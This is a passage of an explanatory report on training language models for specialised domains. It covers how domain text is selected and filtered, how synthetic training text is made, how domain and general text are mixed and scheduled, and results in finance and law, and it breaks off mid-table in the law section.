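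The best-known search method comes from Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to collect mathematical pages in four steps:

1. The team trained a simple classifier on 500,000 pages from an existing mathematical collection, OpenWebMath, and 500,000 random web pages.
2. The classifier scored 40 billion pages from Common Crawl, and the team kept the highest-scoring ones, which came to 40 billion tokens in the first round.
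3. The team listed every website from which the classifier had picked more than 10% of the pages. People then marked the sections of those sites that contained mathematics.
4. Pages in those sections that the classifier had missed joined the training examples, and the team retrained the classifier and scanned the crawl again.

The human check matters because a classifier retrained only on its own selections would keep finding the same kind of page. After four rounds, the team had 35.5 million pages with 120 billion tokens. It stopped there because it had already collected nearly 98% of them by the third round. Although the last round added few new pages, the collection could still have been missing whole categories that neither the classifier nor the human reviewers had noticed.

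The team tested the new corpus by training 1.3-billion-parameter models on different mathematical corpora, for 150 billion tokens each. The new corpus raised accuracy on grade-school word problems from 2.9% to 23.8%, compared with 11.5% for OpenWebMath. OpenWebMath is small enough that training repeated it about 11 times, so the new corpus's larger size probably explains part of its lead. A model trained on a corpus made up mostly of research papers scored 2.7%, no better than with no mathematical training, and text written by experts for experts was evidently a poor way to teach a small model school mathematics.

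Later projects trained and tested their classifiers differently. *MegaMath* (2025) used a large language model to label pages for a second round of classifier training. Its first classifier had an F1 score above 90% on pages like its training examples, which hid how it performed elsewhere, so the project added textbooks, forum posts and research papers to the test set. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) trained a classifier with fewer than 300 million parameters to imitate a large model's judgments.

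*Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs* (Okochi, Sim and Okada, 2026) describes a Japanese finance corpus. The researchers, mostly at Nomura Research Institute, built it by running a finance classifier and a quality filter over Common Crawl and other public collections. They do not give the corpus's size or say whether they repeated the process. Continued pretraining on the corpus before fine-tuning added 1.1 and 2.9 points to two models' average scores on finance tests.

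The researchers put most of their effort into the fine-tuning data. A language model started from 135 finance terms and 20 general ones and generated related topics, then questions, then conversations with worked reasoning. The same model graded the conversations, and the researchers kept only those with full marks on all five criteria, which excluded 24.6%. Accuracy was the most common weakness. A model that grades its own output will probably miss errors that come from false information it has learned, so some mistakes are likely to remain.

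### Importance resampling

A classifier with a cutoff favours the pages most typical of a field. If a developer wants court rulings, for example, the top of the ranking might be full of criminal appeals and contain few tax cases. Importance resampling instead tries to select text with the same mix of words as a sample of the desired text. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, give each document i a weight:

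w(i) = p(z(i)) / q(z(i))

Here z(i) is a count of the document's words and two-word phrases. For "Alice is eating", the software counts "Alice", "is", "eating", "Alice is" and "is eating". The function p gives the probability of those counts based on word frequencies in the target sample, and q does the same for the whole crawl. The software then draws documents at random without replacement, with these probabilities on the first draw:

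probability of drawing document i = w(i) / (sum of all weights)

If "plaintiff" is one word in 1,000 in court rulings but one in 50,000 in the crawl, each appearance multiplies a page's weight by 50. If "recipe" is 50 times rarer in rulings than in the crawl, each appearance divides the weight by 50. Because the draw is random, pages with lower weights can still be selected, which keeps the text varied.

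Xie and colleagues tested the method by continuing to train RoBERTa, a 2019 model for classifying text, and fine-tuning it on eight tasks. The table shows F1 scores out of 100. One task, ChemProt, is about interactions between chemicals and proteins.

| Text for continued pretraining | Average of eight tasks | ChemProt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| Random selection | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| Sources chosen by experts | 83.5 | 84.2 |
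| Highest classifier scores | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| Importance resampling | 83.8 | 85.5 |

The method matched expert selection on average, but so did taking the pages with the highest classifier scores. Its main advantage is how little work it takes, since it chose 100 million documents in 4.5 hours on one 96-core machine. Choosing the right target sample mattered more than the method. Text selected for the wrong task lowered scores by 6% on average in the worst pairings.

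*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) finds that the formula favours short documents, a serious drawback when collecting long ones such as court rulings. Most words in an ordinary web page are slightly less common in the target than in the crawl, and each one lowers the page's weight a little, so longer pages tend to get lower weights. Averaging the words' effects instead of adding them up reduces this bias. Xie and colleagues used examples of a fixed length, so their tests would not have revealed it.

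### Turning documents into exercises

Training on domain text can teach a model facts and still make it worse at answering questions. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023) continued training LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, on medical abstracts, financial news and court opinions. The extra training improved results in all three fields when they then fine-tuned the model on each task, but it worsened results in medicine and finance when they prompted the model without this fine-tuning. They suggest that text from a single field contains too few kinds of question and answer.

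Their remedy, AdaptLLM, adds exercises to each document. Software creates them by searching for telltale words and filling in templates, without needing a large model. Suppose a news article contains the sentences "The company lost its largest customer. Therefore, it cut its profit forecast." The word "therefore" suggests that the second sentence follows from the first, so the software adds a question about whether it does, with the answer "Yes". The software also uses phrases such as "due to" to create questions about causes, and it uses the article's title as the answer to a request for a summary. The team also mixed in general instructions, which are example requests and answers on many subjects.

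| Further training of LLaMA-7B | Medicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 58.6 | 34.2 |
| Original documents | 41.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| Documents with exercises | 44.3 | 60.0 | 37.0 |
| General instructions only | 43.3 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Documents with exercises, plus general instructions | 47.3 | 63.4 | 38.5 |

The combination did best in every field. But in finance and law, the general instructions alone produced most of the gain, even though they covered neither subject. Much of what the model lacked was practice at answering questions. Current assistants get plenty of such practice in post-training, so the exercises would probably help them less than they helped a base model from 2023.

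### Many texts from a few documents

A company's internal handbook may state a fact only once, which is rarely enough for a model to learn it. Suppose one page states that Marta Ruiz runs the Lyon plant, and another that the Lyon plant makes valves. A model trained on both pages may fail to answer who is responsible for valves, because no page connects the two facts. It may also answer correctly when asked what Ruiz runs but fail when asked who runs the Lyon plant, which researchers call the reversal curse. Text that states the same facts in different directions and combinations trains the model on each.

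Yang, Band and colleagues automated this with a method called EntiGraph in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024). A language model first lists the people, places and concepts in a document. It then writes a new text about each pair and about groups of three, explaining how the document relates them. In the example, one of these texts would be about Ruiz and valves.

EntiGraph used GPT-4 to turn 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, into 455 million tokens of text. Further training on this text raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the originals, answered without access to the texts, from 39.5% to 56.2%. Guessing would score 25%. Training on the original texts made the model slightly worse than no further training. Training on repeated paraphrases of them helped, but the gains soon slowed, and at 38 million tokens the paraphrases were clearly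 less effective than the same amount of EntiGraph text. Each doubling of the EntiGraph text added roughly the same number of percentage points.

If EntiGraph works as intended, it rearranges the facts in the documents and adds none of its own. In the team's mathematical model, accuracy eventually levels off because the method can connect two things only if a chain of stated facts links them.

For many companies, a search tool would be a simpler solution. When software found the relevant passages and put them in the prompt, the Llama model without EntiGraph training scored 60.4%, more than the EntiGraph-trained model scored without search. Combining search with EntiGraph training raised the score to 62.6%. The search was easy, though, because the questions named the article and its author, and the software found the right article over 99% of the time.

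The quality of synthetic text also depends on how faithfully the model writing it keeps to the source. Huang and colleagues had language models rewrite French medical pages for different genres and audiences. A standard version of this method produced worse training data than the original pages. A stricter version, which kept the medical content dense and forbade invented facts, did much better with three of the five models they tried, but worse than the original pages with the other two.

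### What courts remove and what they keep

Adding domain text can also add material that a developer would normally remove. Court records, for example, describe violence, quote slurs and contain the personal details of people who never chose to appear in them. Henderson and colleagues proposed learning from the courts, which have long had to balance openness against privacy and decency.

Almost every legal system the researchers examined protects the identities of minors, and none normally allows the publication of birth dates, identity numbers or bank account numbers. In US federal courts, the ban on birth dates applies even to dates that are already public, so the fact that a web page is public is a weak reason to keep such details in the training data. Other privacy rules vary by country. German judgments omit all identifying information, while US courts name the parties in most civil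 cases. The researchers recommend the US rules as a minimum.

Courts also make exceptions depending on the circumstances, and a model can learn some of them. The team trained a small classifier on US immigration appeals to predict whether a decision would use a pseudonym, and it reached an F1 score of about 80%. Adding a sentence about torture or an asylum claim to a biography made the classifier more likely to recommend a pseudonym, while adding one about a criminal offence made it less likely to. Federal regulations make a similar distinction.

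Courts distinguish between using a slur and quoting one. Professional rules forbid judges and lawyers to use racist slurs, but a judge in a discrimination case may quote exactly what a supervisor said to an employee. Henderson and colleagues suggest that developers likewise remove deliberate abuse and keep quotations. They warn that a long quotation could fill the 512 tokens that some models of the time could read at once, so the model would see no sign that it was a quotation. Current models can read far longer passages, which weakens that objection.

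### How general filters delete domain text

Existing toxicity filters cannot draw this distinction reliably. Henderson and colleagues ran four classifiers on sentences from US Supreme Court rulings, including the civil rights rulings *Hunter* and *Loving*. The sentence from *Loving* describes the ban on interracial marriage that the court struck down. The sentence from *Dred Scott* denies citizenship to the descendants of slaves.

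| Ruling | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | ToxiGen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the ToxiGen classifier would flag both civil rights rulings and pass the racist one, whose language is old-fashioned and formal. The other three classifiers would pass all of the rulings.

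Filters that score documents in pieces are more likely to wrongly remove long documents. Suppose a filter divides each document into 500-character pieces, wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and removes any document with a flagged piece. If the errors are independent, a harmless web page of three pieces has a 3% chance of removal, while a harmless court ruling of 100 pieces has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Scoring longer passages, however, can miss abusive text. When Henderson and colleagues took the sentences that the ToxiGen classifier rated most toxic and added up to two sentences on either side, the scores fell by 55 to 57 percentage points, even for some plainly abusive sentences.

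The quality filter that Longpre and colleagues used gave biomedical papers low scores, so such filters can reduce the share of text from fields like medicine. Suppose 2% of a corpus is medical papers, and a filter keeps 60% of the general pages but only 15% of the papers. The papers' share then falls to about 0.5%, and the developer would have to use each remaining paper four times to bring the share back to 2%.

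Filtering ordinary web pages for quality, however, improved answers to biomedical questions. When Longpre and colleagues removed the lowest-rated 9% of C4, the answers improved by 6.1%, probably because most of what they removed was junk. The gain shrank to 1.7% when they removed more than half of the corpus. Toxicity filtering made biomedical answers about 3% worse at most thresholds. A mild quality filter may thus help a developer find medical pages on the web but do harm if the developer also applies it to a collection of medical papers.

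One solution is to combine rules with a trained model, so that a page is not rejected just for containing many symbols. *CuraWeb* (2026) did this, and the share of science, technology and mathematics documents rose from 19.7% after the rule-based step to 33.6% in the final selection. It also used importance sampling, so the filter may explain only part of the increase.

Huang and colleagues replaced the general idea of quality with a measure suited to medicine:

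density = characters in medical terms / all characters

They trained models to label and classify French medical text, using the same amount of computing for each filter. On a combined scale from 0 to 100, unfiltered medical web pages scored 45, pages with high educational quality scored 59, and pages with a density of at least 0.1 scored 78. Requiring both raised the score to 81, but a stricter density threshold of 0.2 lowered it to 71. Some of these differences are within the margin of error. A model that writes answers may also need more plain explanation in its training text than one that only labels terms.

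## How much domain text to add, and when

After collecting domain text, a developer has to decide how much of the training data it should make up and when to use it. Mixing it with general text from early in training has usually worked better than saving all of it for the end. However, most of the evidence comes from models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and many organisations can't start early because they can only retrain a model that somebody else has finished.

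Suppose an insurance company has 300 million tokens of claims reports, or about 3,000 books' worth. It could use them in five ways:

| Route | What the model reads | Who can do it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on a mixture | General text, with the reports as one small source among many | Someone training a model from scratch | The reports are too rare to have much effect |
| Repetition throughout pretraining | The same, but with the reports repeated many times | Someone training a model from scratch | The model memorises the reports |
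| Mid-training | General text first, then a mixture with a larger share of reports | Someone with an unfinished model | The reports come too late or in too high a share |
| Continued pretraining | The reports, with or without general text, after pretraining has ended | Anyone with the weights | The model forgets other subjects |
| Fine-tuning | The reports alone, or questions and answers based on them, for a short time | Anyone with the weights | Both memorising and forgetting |

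All five routes can use the next-token loss described at the beginning. They differ in the text over which training averages that loss. If p is the share of general text, training minimises

loss = (1 − p) × loss on domain text + p × loss on general text

If claims reports make up 1% of the pretraining tokens, p is 0.99. If the company fine-tunes a model on the reports alone, p is 0, and nothing in the objective stops the model from getting worse at everything else.

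### What each source contributes

When Longpre and colleagues removed one source at a time from the Pile, answers to academic questions got worse without general web pages (Common Crawl) but not without academic papers. Part of the difference may be due to size, since Common Crawl was about twice as large as the academic collection (27% of the data compared with 13%).

A domain's size does not fully explain its effect on the score, however. Removing books, which made up only 7% of the data, lowered the average score by 2.7%, while removing code and mathematics, which made up 19%, lowered it by 0.1%. None of the questions required programming, so the second result is weak evidence about the value of code.

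Removing books or either of the two collections of web pages also had some of the effects of a toxicity filter. The models wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising toxicity.

### Forgetting and replay

Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities during later training. For example, in *Data Mixing Agent*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of web text and then continued its training on mathematical text alone. Its average score on four maths tests rose from 8.9% to 32.8%, but its average on eight general tests fell from 52.8% to 41.4%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, dropped to 27%, barely better than guessing.

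The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing general text into the domain training. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much of it a model needs. The team, at Apple, pretrained models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and ran 1,500 rounds of fine-tuning on 12 kinds of text, with up to 30 million domain tokens and up to 5% replay. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on general text, and found that this formula predicts it well:

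rise in general loss = A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + c

D is the number of unique domain tokens, N is the number of parameters, and p is the share of replayed text. The other symbols are constants fitted separately for each domain. Forgetting therefore increases with more domain text and decreases with a larger model. Replay reduces forgetting as much as making the model 1 + B × p times larger would.

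For US court opinions, B is 263 and α is 0.78. Replaying 1% general text then has the same effect as making the model 3.6 times larger, which reduces the first part of the formula by a factor of 2.7. For computer-generated maths problems, which look much less like web text, that part falls by a factor of about 28. Adding general text does not reduce the constant c, a rise of about 0.05. Bethune and colleagues recommend 1% as a rule of thumb, and it hardly affected how well the models learned the domain. The insurer has ten times as much text as their largest datasets, so it might need more than 1%.

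Replay can even improve performance in the target domain. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models of 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million came from the target domain. They calculated that a model trained without replay would have needed 1.87 times as much domain text to reach the same loss on instructions and answers, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code. Bethune and colleagues also saw a small improvement when domain text was scarce, and think the general text makes the model less prone to memorise the domain text.

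The benefit of replay depended on how rare the domain had been in pretraining. When Kotha and Liang moved three quarters of the code into the earlier stage, replay no longer helped and sometimes did harm. They also tested Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters in two domains that Meta had probably included very little of. Replay raised accuracy by up to 4.5% on navigating websites and by 2% on answering questions in Basque. Meta has not published its pretraining data, so they replayed similar public text, as most companies would have to. The added training time is modest, with 20% replay making training 25% longer.

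### Repeating domain text throughout pretraining

A developer who trains a model from scratch could include the domain text from the start. In March 2026, researchers at a data-curation company tested this with one-billion-parameter models, each trained on 200 billion tokens. They used three domain datasets of about 300 million tokens: music in written notation, chemistry, and mathematical proofs. They pretrained some models on general text alone and others on a mix in which domain text made up between 0.1% and 5% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned every model on the same domain text, stopping when the loss on unseen examples began to rise.

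A small dataset has to repeat many times to fill even a small share of such a long run. If T is the number of pretraining tokens, δ the domain share and |D| the size of the dataset, the number of passes is

E = T × δ / |D|

With a 5% share, that is 200 billion × 0.05 / 300 million, or about 33 passes. A 1% share gives about 7.

| Domain text | Reduction in domain loss after fine-tuning | Saving in pretraining tokens for the same loss | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
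|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The last column compares the small model with one three times its size whose training included no domain text until fine-tuning. The 133% figure means the small model did better than the large one on proofs. Repeating the domain text early also reduced forgetting and raised accuracy by up to 6 percentage points on a maths test and 4 on a music test. Replaying general text during fine-tuning did not make up for leaving the domain text out of pretraining.

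A model that had already been trained on the music 33 times overfitted less during fine-tuning than a model that had not been trained on it before. Overfitting means that a model keeps improving on its training text while getting worse on new text of the same kind. The researchers think that the general text surrounding each domain passage in pretraining discourages memorisation, an effect that is absent when fine-tuning on domain text alone.

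They conclude that fine-tuning a large existing model often costs more in the long run than pretraining a smaller specialised one, which is cheaper to run. By their estimate, the saving pays for the extra training after the model has processed about a trillion tokens. An insurer whose staff used 100 million tokens a day would take 27 years to reach that point. A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the larger model was trained on only 200 billion tokens. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion, so the free models that a company would actually fine-tune are much stronger. The researchers' employer also has a commercial interest in the answer, because a firm that pretrains its own model has more data to curate than one that fine-tunes somebody else's.

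Their results are more useful to developers who are going to pretrain a model anyway. The gain was larger for text unlike the rest of the corpus. In a separate experiment on translating English into Japanese, early exposure to translated sentences reduced the loss by about 2% when 10% of the other text was Japanese, and by about 5% when only 0.1% was Japanese.

The best share of music also depended on the length of training. In runs of under 30 billion tokens, 10% worked best. In much longer runs, 10% led to overfitting and 2% to 5% was better. When only 3 or 30 million tokens of music were available, repeating them early in training could do more harm than good. For the 30-million-token set, it was better to train on 180 billion tokens first and then add music as 1% of the data, which amounted to about 7 passes over the set. The same schedule meant 67 passes over the 3-million-token set,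 and the model overfitted badly.

To choose a share without trying them all, the researchers predict the loss on new domain text as the sum of two curves:

loss on new text = (A × T^b + C) + G × T^g

The part in brackets is the loss on the training text, which falls during training because b is negative. The last term is the gap between the loss on training text and the loss on new text, which grows because g is positive. All the constants except A depend on the domain share. The model starts to overfit when the gap grows faster than the training loss falls. Fitted to runs with shares of up to 5%, the formula correctly predicted that a model trained with a 10% share would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens, after about 23 passes over the domain text. But the formula has twelve constants to fit, so a developer still needs several trial runs.

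### Mid-training and later retraining

Mid-training needs less planning than repeating domain text from the start, and it can still do much better than fine-tuning a finished model. In Kotha and Liang's experiments, saving the domain text for the end of one continuous run worked as well as ordinary fine-tuning with 9.9 times as much data for code, 6.4 times for mathematics and 2.8 times for instructions. They kept the learning rate steady for most of the run and lowered it sharply in the last tenth. Fine-tuning has to raise the rate again after it has fallen, which probably explains the difference. They therefore ask developers to publish a version of each model from just before the rate falls.

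Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, tested which subjects benefit from adding specialised text partway through pretraining, a step called mid-training. They pretrained models of 70 million to one billion parameters on 128 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on various tasks. Making code 20% of the mid-training text lowered the largest model's loss on Python programs after fine-tuning from 2.17 to 1.89. A 12% share of mathematics lowered the loss on school maths problems from 0.94 to 0.85. Adding mathematics did not help with code, and adding general instructions or better web pages made almost no difference to any task. Liu and colleagues describe mid-training as a bridge that helps most when the final task is far from ordinary web text and the added text lies between the two.

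They also found that a mixture worked better than a complete switch to domain text. A 160-million-parameter model trained on 20% code from early on had a loss of 2.13 on Python after fine-tuning, compared with 2.22 for one trained only on code for the last third of pretraining. The second model was trained on about twice as much code, so a shortage of code cannot explain its worse result. But it also started on code later, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of starting later from the effect of training only on code.

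The team varied both the starting point and the share of code in their two smallest models. An 80% share gave the best results when it began early, but did much worse than a 10% share when it began after 105 billion tokens. A developer therefore cannot make up for a late start by adding more domain text. Liu and colleagues suggest that models become less adaptable as training proceeds. The learning rate had also fallen to a small fraction of its peak by then, so a late start might work better with a schedule like Kotha and Liang's.

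Including domain text in pretraining can help a specialised model retain its domain knowledge when a customer later retrains it for another purpose, even if earlier tests show no benefit. In one experiment in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 135 million parameters on general text with varying amounts of music text, trained them on music text until they stopped improving, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. All the models were about equally good at music before the chemistry training, but those that had seen music text during pretraining forgot less of it afterwards.

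The extra music alone could explain that result, so the team ran a second experiment in which every model read each piece exactly once. Moving more of the music into pretraining made the models worse at music before the chemistry training and better after it. Feng and colleagues conclude that a developer should divide scarce data between the two stages. In a simplified mathematical model, they show that early exposure can lead a model to learn features specific to a subject, which later training on other subjects does not change. Without early exposure, the model adapts features it also uses for other subjects, and later training overwrites them. The team saw a similar pattern in models with one billion parameters, but did not test reinforcement learning or more than one pass over the domain text in pretraining.

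### A formula for the best share

For continued pretraining of a finished model, Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, offer a way to calculate the share. They continued the training of three Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on code, mathematics, law, chemistry, music and medicine. They tried nine shares for each subject, from no domain text to nothing else, and fitted this formula:

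loss = k + A / N^α + B × r^η / D^β + C / (r + ε)^γ

N is the number of parameters, D is the total number of training tokens, and r is the share of those tokens that come from the kind of text on which the loss is measured. The remaining symbols are fitted constants, with ε included only to keep the last term finite when r is 0. A developer fits the formula twice, once for domain text and once for general text. Raising the domain share lowers the loss on domain text but raises it on general text, so the best share depends on how much general ability the developer will give up.

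In one example, the team planned to train the 1.8-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of general and chemistry text, and would accept a 3% rise in general loss. The formula gave a mix of 92.4% chemistry and 7.6% general text. In training, the general loss rose from 2.860 to 2.945, just inside the limit, and the chemistry loss was within 0.001 of the prediction. The general share was much larger than the 1% that Bethune and colleagues recommend, but their datasets were hundreds of times smaller, and forgetting grows with the amount of domain text.

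The second example assumed only 5 billion tokens of music and unlimited general text. The formula gave a 73.2% share of music, which produced the lowest music loss of the ten shares tested, 0.731. At 80% the loss was 0.740, so adding some general text improved the model's performance on music, as in Kotha and Liang's experiments. At 20% the loss was 0.749, even though the model trained for more than three times as long. All ten losses were within about 2.5% of each other, so a rough guess at the share would have worked nearly as well.

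### When a small share teaches almost nothing

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that the learning of individual facts can increase abruptly as the share of domain text rises, whereas the formulas above describe smooth improvement until overfitting sets in. They mixed educational web pages with biographies of 320,000 invented people, giving each person a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. Models with 70 million parameters learned almost none of these facts when the biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and began to learn them steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, given four times as many people to learn, got almost nothing right at 30% and about 80% right at 40%.

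Longer training hardly helped. At a 20% share, the smaller model saw every biography about 3,000 times and still answered almost no questions correctly.

Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem. A model can store only so much, and it minimises its loss by using each bit of capacity for whatever reduces the loss most. Learning where an invented person was born helps only when that person comes up. If that happens rarely, the model does better to use the space for patterns that recur across the web. Larger models have already learned the most valuable general patterns, so rarer facts become worth storing. The minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact therefore falls as the model's size M increases:

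minimum frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

Here α describes how quickly the loss on general text falls as model size increases. In their experiments the whole exponent was about 1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found a similar pattern in three families of published models, using visits to Wikipedia articles to measure how common a fact is.

The theory implies that discarding some of the facts can help a model learn more. Keeping only half the biographies doubles how often each remaining one appears, which raised the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy from nearly zero to 37%. Stating the facts more briefly also helps. When the team supplemented real Wikipedia biographies with short entries giving a name, birth date and occupation, amounting to 30% of the original text, a model learned 20 times as many facts.

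Facts in a real dataset vary widely in frequency and difficulty, so a developer would rarely see such a sharp threshold for the whole dataset. The shares of 30% and more also reflect the use of tiny models and huge lists of unrelated facts. This probably explains why 1% to 5% was enough in the data-curation company's experiments, which measured loss on music, chemistry and proofs. Much of that text follows regular patterns that a model can learn without memorising each example. If the insurer's reports were a tiny part of a model's pretraining data, the model might similarly learn how claims reports are written but not what any particular policy covers.

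Gu and colleagues found that in their 410-million-parameter model, a rise of 0.05 in general loss went with a drop of about 2 percentage points on general tests, which they considered the most a developer should accept. By that standard, the 3% limit in the chemistry example was generous, since it allowed a rise of 0.085.

### Letting software choose the mixture

A formula that covers only one domain's share is of limited use to a developer who has to balance dozens of sources. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes RegMix, a widely used method that works much like the search for the Olmo 3 mixture. RegMix trains small models on random mixtures, uses their results to predict how well many untried mixtures would do, and picks the one with the best predicted result for the large model.

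The method assumes that a mixture that works well for small models also works well for large ones. The critical shares that Gu and colleagues found give reason to doubt this. A small model may learn nothing from a source that would help a large one, and the software would then give that source too little weight. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) adds that very small models tend to give inaccurate results when developers want to improve mathematics and code together, because they have had too little training to do either.

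Developers can reduce this problem by using larger test models. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training about 60 test models for each experiment, each with about half a billion parameters and trained on about 60 billion tokens. Choosing one mixture therefore took about 3.6 trillion tokens of training.

Newer methods change the mixture during training. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) predicts the best mixture for each stage from small models' losses throughout their training, instead of only their final losses. For a one-billion-parameter model, this worked better than a fixed mixture and needed only a quarter as many small models.

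Yang and colleagues trained a separate small network to adjust the mixture during continued pretraining. They trained it on 384 practice runs in which the mixture changed at random and general knowledge and mathematics were scored at each step. In the experiment where training on mathematics alone had reduced general ability to 41.4%, the network's mixture kept it at 54.0% and achieved a maths score of 33.0%. A fixed mixture chosen by RegMix reached 51.4% and 29.3%. Both methods took more than twice as much computing as training on mathematics alone. A trade-off remained with a base model pretrained on different web text, where the network again preserved general ability but lost about 2 points in mathematics.

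## Results in finance, law and medicine

Training on domain text has improved small models in finance, in Korean and Chinese law, and in German medicine. However, few of the experiments separate the effect of the text from the effect of fine-tuning. In English-language medicine, most specialised models were no better than the general models they were built on. The strongest general models now usually beat specialised ones, so domain training mainly suits organisations that need a small model, hold data that nobody else has, or work in a language other than English.

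A fair test of whether training on domain text helps compares a specialised model with its own base model and gives each one prompts that suit it. Published comparisons often don't meet both conditions. For example, *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) reports that open medical models consistently beat general ones of the same size at clinical reasoning. One of the medical models, BioMistral, scored higher than Llama 2. But BioMistral is based on Mistral 7B, which is newer than Llama 2, so its higher score may not be due to medical text at all.

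### Finance

Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained BloombergGPT from scratch on a corpus of 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text (*BloombergGPT*, 2023). Most of the financial text came from the web, and the category for Bloomberg's own text made up only 0.7% of the corpus.

*FinGPT* (2023), which describes an open alternative to BloombergGPT, puts the cost of training BloombergGPT at $2.67 million and reports that it beat existing models by a wide margin on a range of financial tasks. Those models differed from BloombergGPT in much more than financial text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that text. Training a matching 50-billion-parameter model on general text alone, as a control, would have roughly doubled the cost.

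Continuing to train an existing model costs far less. In *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, Ponnock (2025) trained two Llama 3.2 models, with one and three billion parameters, on 400 million tokens of filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The text came from ten years of annual reports, quarterly reports and shareholder-meeting statements by 1,000 companies. Ponnock kept long passages of prose, such as discussions of risk, and discarded whatever did not convert cleanly to text. Training each model took less than ten hours on one chip and would cost about $20 at the $2 per chip-hour used earlier for Olmo 3.

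The loss on unseen filings fell for both models, mostly within the first 200 million tokens. The loss on Wikipedia articles changed by only about 0.01, so the models forgot almost nothing. Ponnock describes the gains as modest and suggests that filings are easy to learn because companies use the same structure and vocabulary every year. The very low learning rate, which limits both learning and forgetting, could also explain these results, and Llama's original training data may already have included filings, since they are public. The experiment compares each model fairly with its own earlier version, but it measures only loss. Ponnock leaves to future work whether the models also got better at tasks such as answering questions about a company.

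Ueda, Portet and colleagues did test financial tasks, in a study of merging, which combines specialised models without any further training (*Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*, 2025). They took three public models that other groups had made from Llama 3 8B by continuing its training on finance, mathematics or Japanese. The simplest merging method treats each model's training as a change to the base model's weights and adds the changes together:

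merged weights = base + λ₁ × (finance − base) + λ₂ × (maths − base)

Each λ sets how much of a change to keep. The table shows average scores on 18 financial tasks, from judging the sentiment of a headline to calculating with figures from a company's accounts.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.9 |
| Maths model | 23.9 |
| Japanese model | 25.3 |
| Finance model | 35.9 |
| Finance model merged with the base | 36.5 |
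| Finance and maths merged | 38.9 |
| All three merged | 37.8 |

One question asked for the difference between a hypothetical investment figure of $20 million and the previous year's actual figure of −$46 million. The finance model took the wrong number from the accounts, and the maths model wrote about something else. The merged model found both numbers and correctly answered 66. On another question, the maths model correctly calculated a 79.5% rise in revenue, but the merged model unnecessarily rescaled one of the figures and answered 0.81%. Two relatively elaborate methods of merging all three models reduced the average to 31.6 and 24.9.

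The researchers tried nine settings for each merge and reported the one that scored best on the same 18 tasks. Choosing the best of nine could explain the small gain from merging the finance model with its base, but probably not the 3-point gain from adding mathematics.

The finance model's 11-point lead over Llama 3 is the strongest evidence here for domain training, but the financial text may not account for all of it. Cheng and colleagues made the model with a method that mixes example tasks into the training text, and in their earlier finance experiments most of the gain came from general instructions. Gains were much smaller in the Nomura study, where every model was also fine-tuned.

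### Law

Colombo and colleagues published SaulLM, an early English-language legal model, in 2024. According to *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), Colombo's team mixed a small share of general text into their legal corpus to reduce forgetting. Two later teams, in South Korea and China, used much more general text than legal text.

Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALMIDM*, started from Mi:dm, an 11.5-billion-parameter model that the telecoms company KT built for Korean. After looking at 20 legal AI services and consulting two lawyers, they chose six tasks for a legal model: summarising rulings, answering questions with or without a document, drafting complaints and petitions, and multiple-choice questions. They continued pretraining the model on about 770 million tokens of legal text and 1.57 billion of general Korean web text.

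Adding the general text improved results on most of the legal tasks. This resembles the benefit of replay that Kotha and Liang found, but the amount of training may also have contributed. If the comparison model trained only on the legal text, it had about a third as much training data.

The team compared the finished model, LegalMidm, with larger general models. They used ratings from GPT-4o and an overlap score, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer.

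| Model | Parameters | Overlap | Rating | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalMidm | 11.5 billion | 41.1 | 7.87 | 65% |
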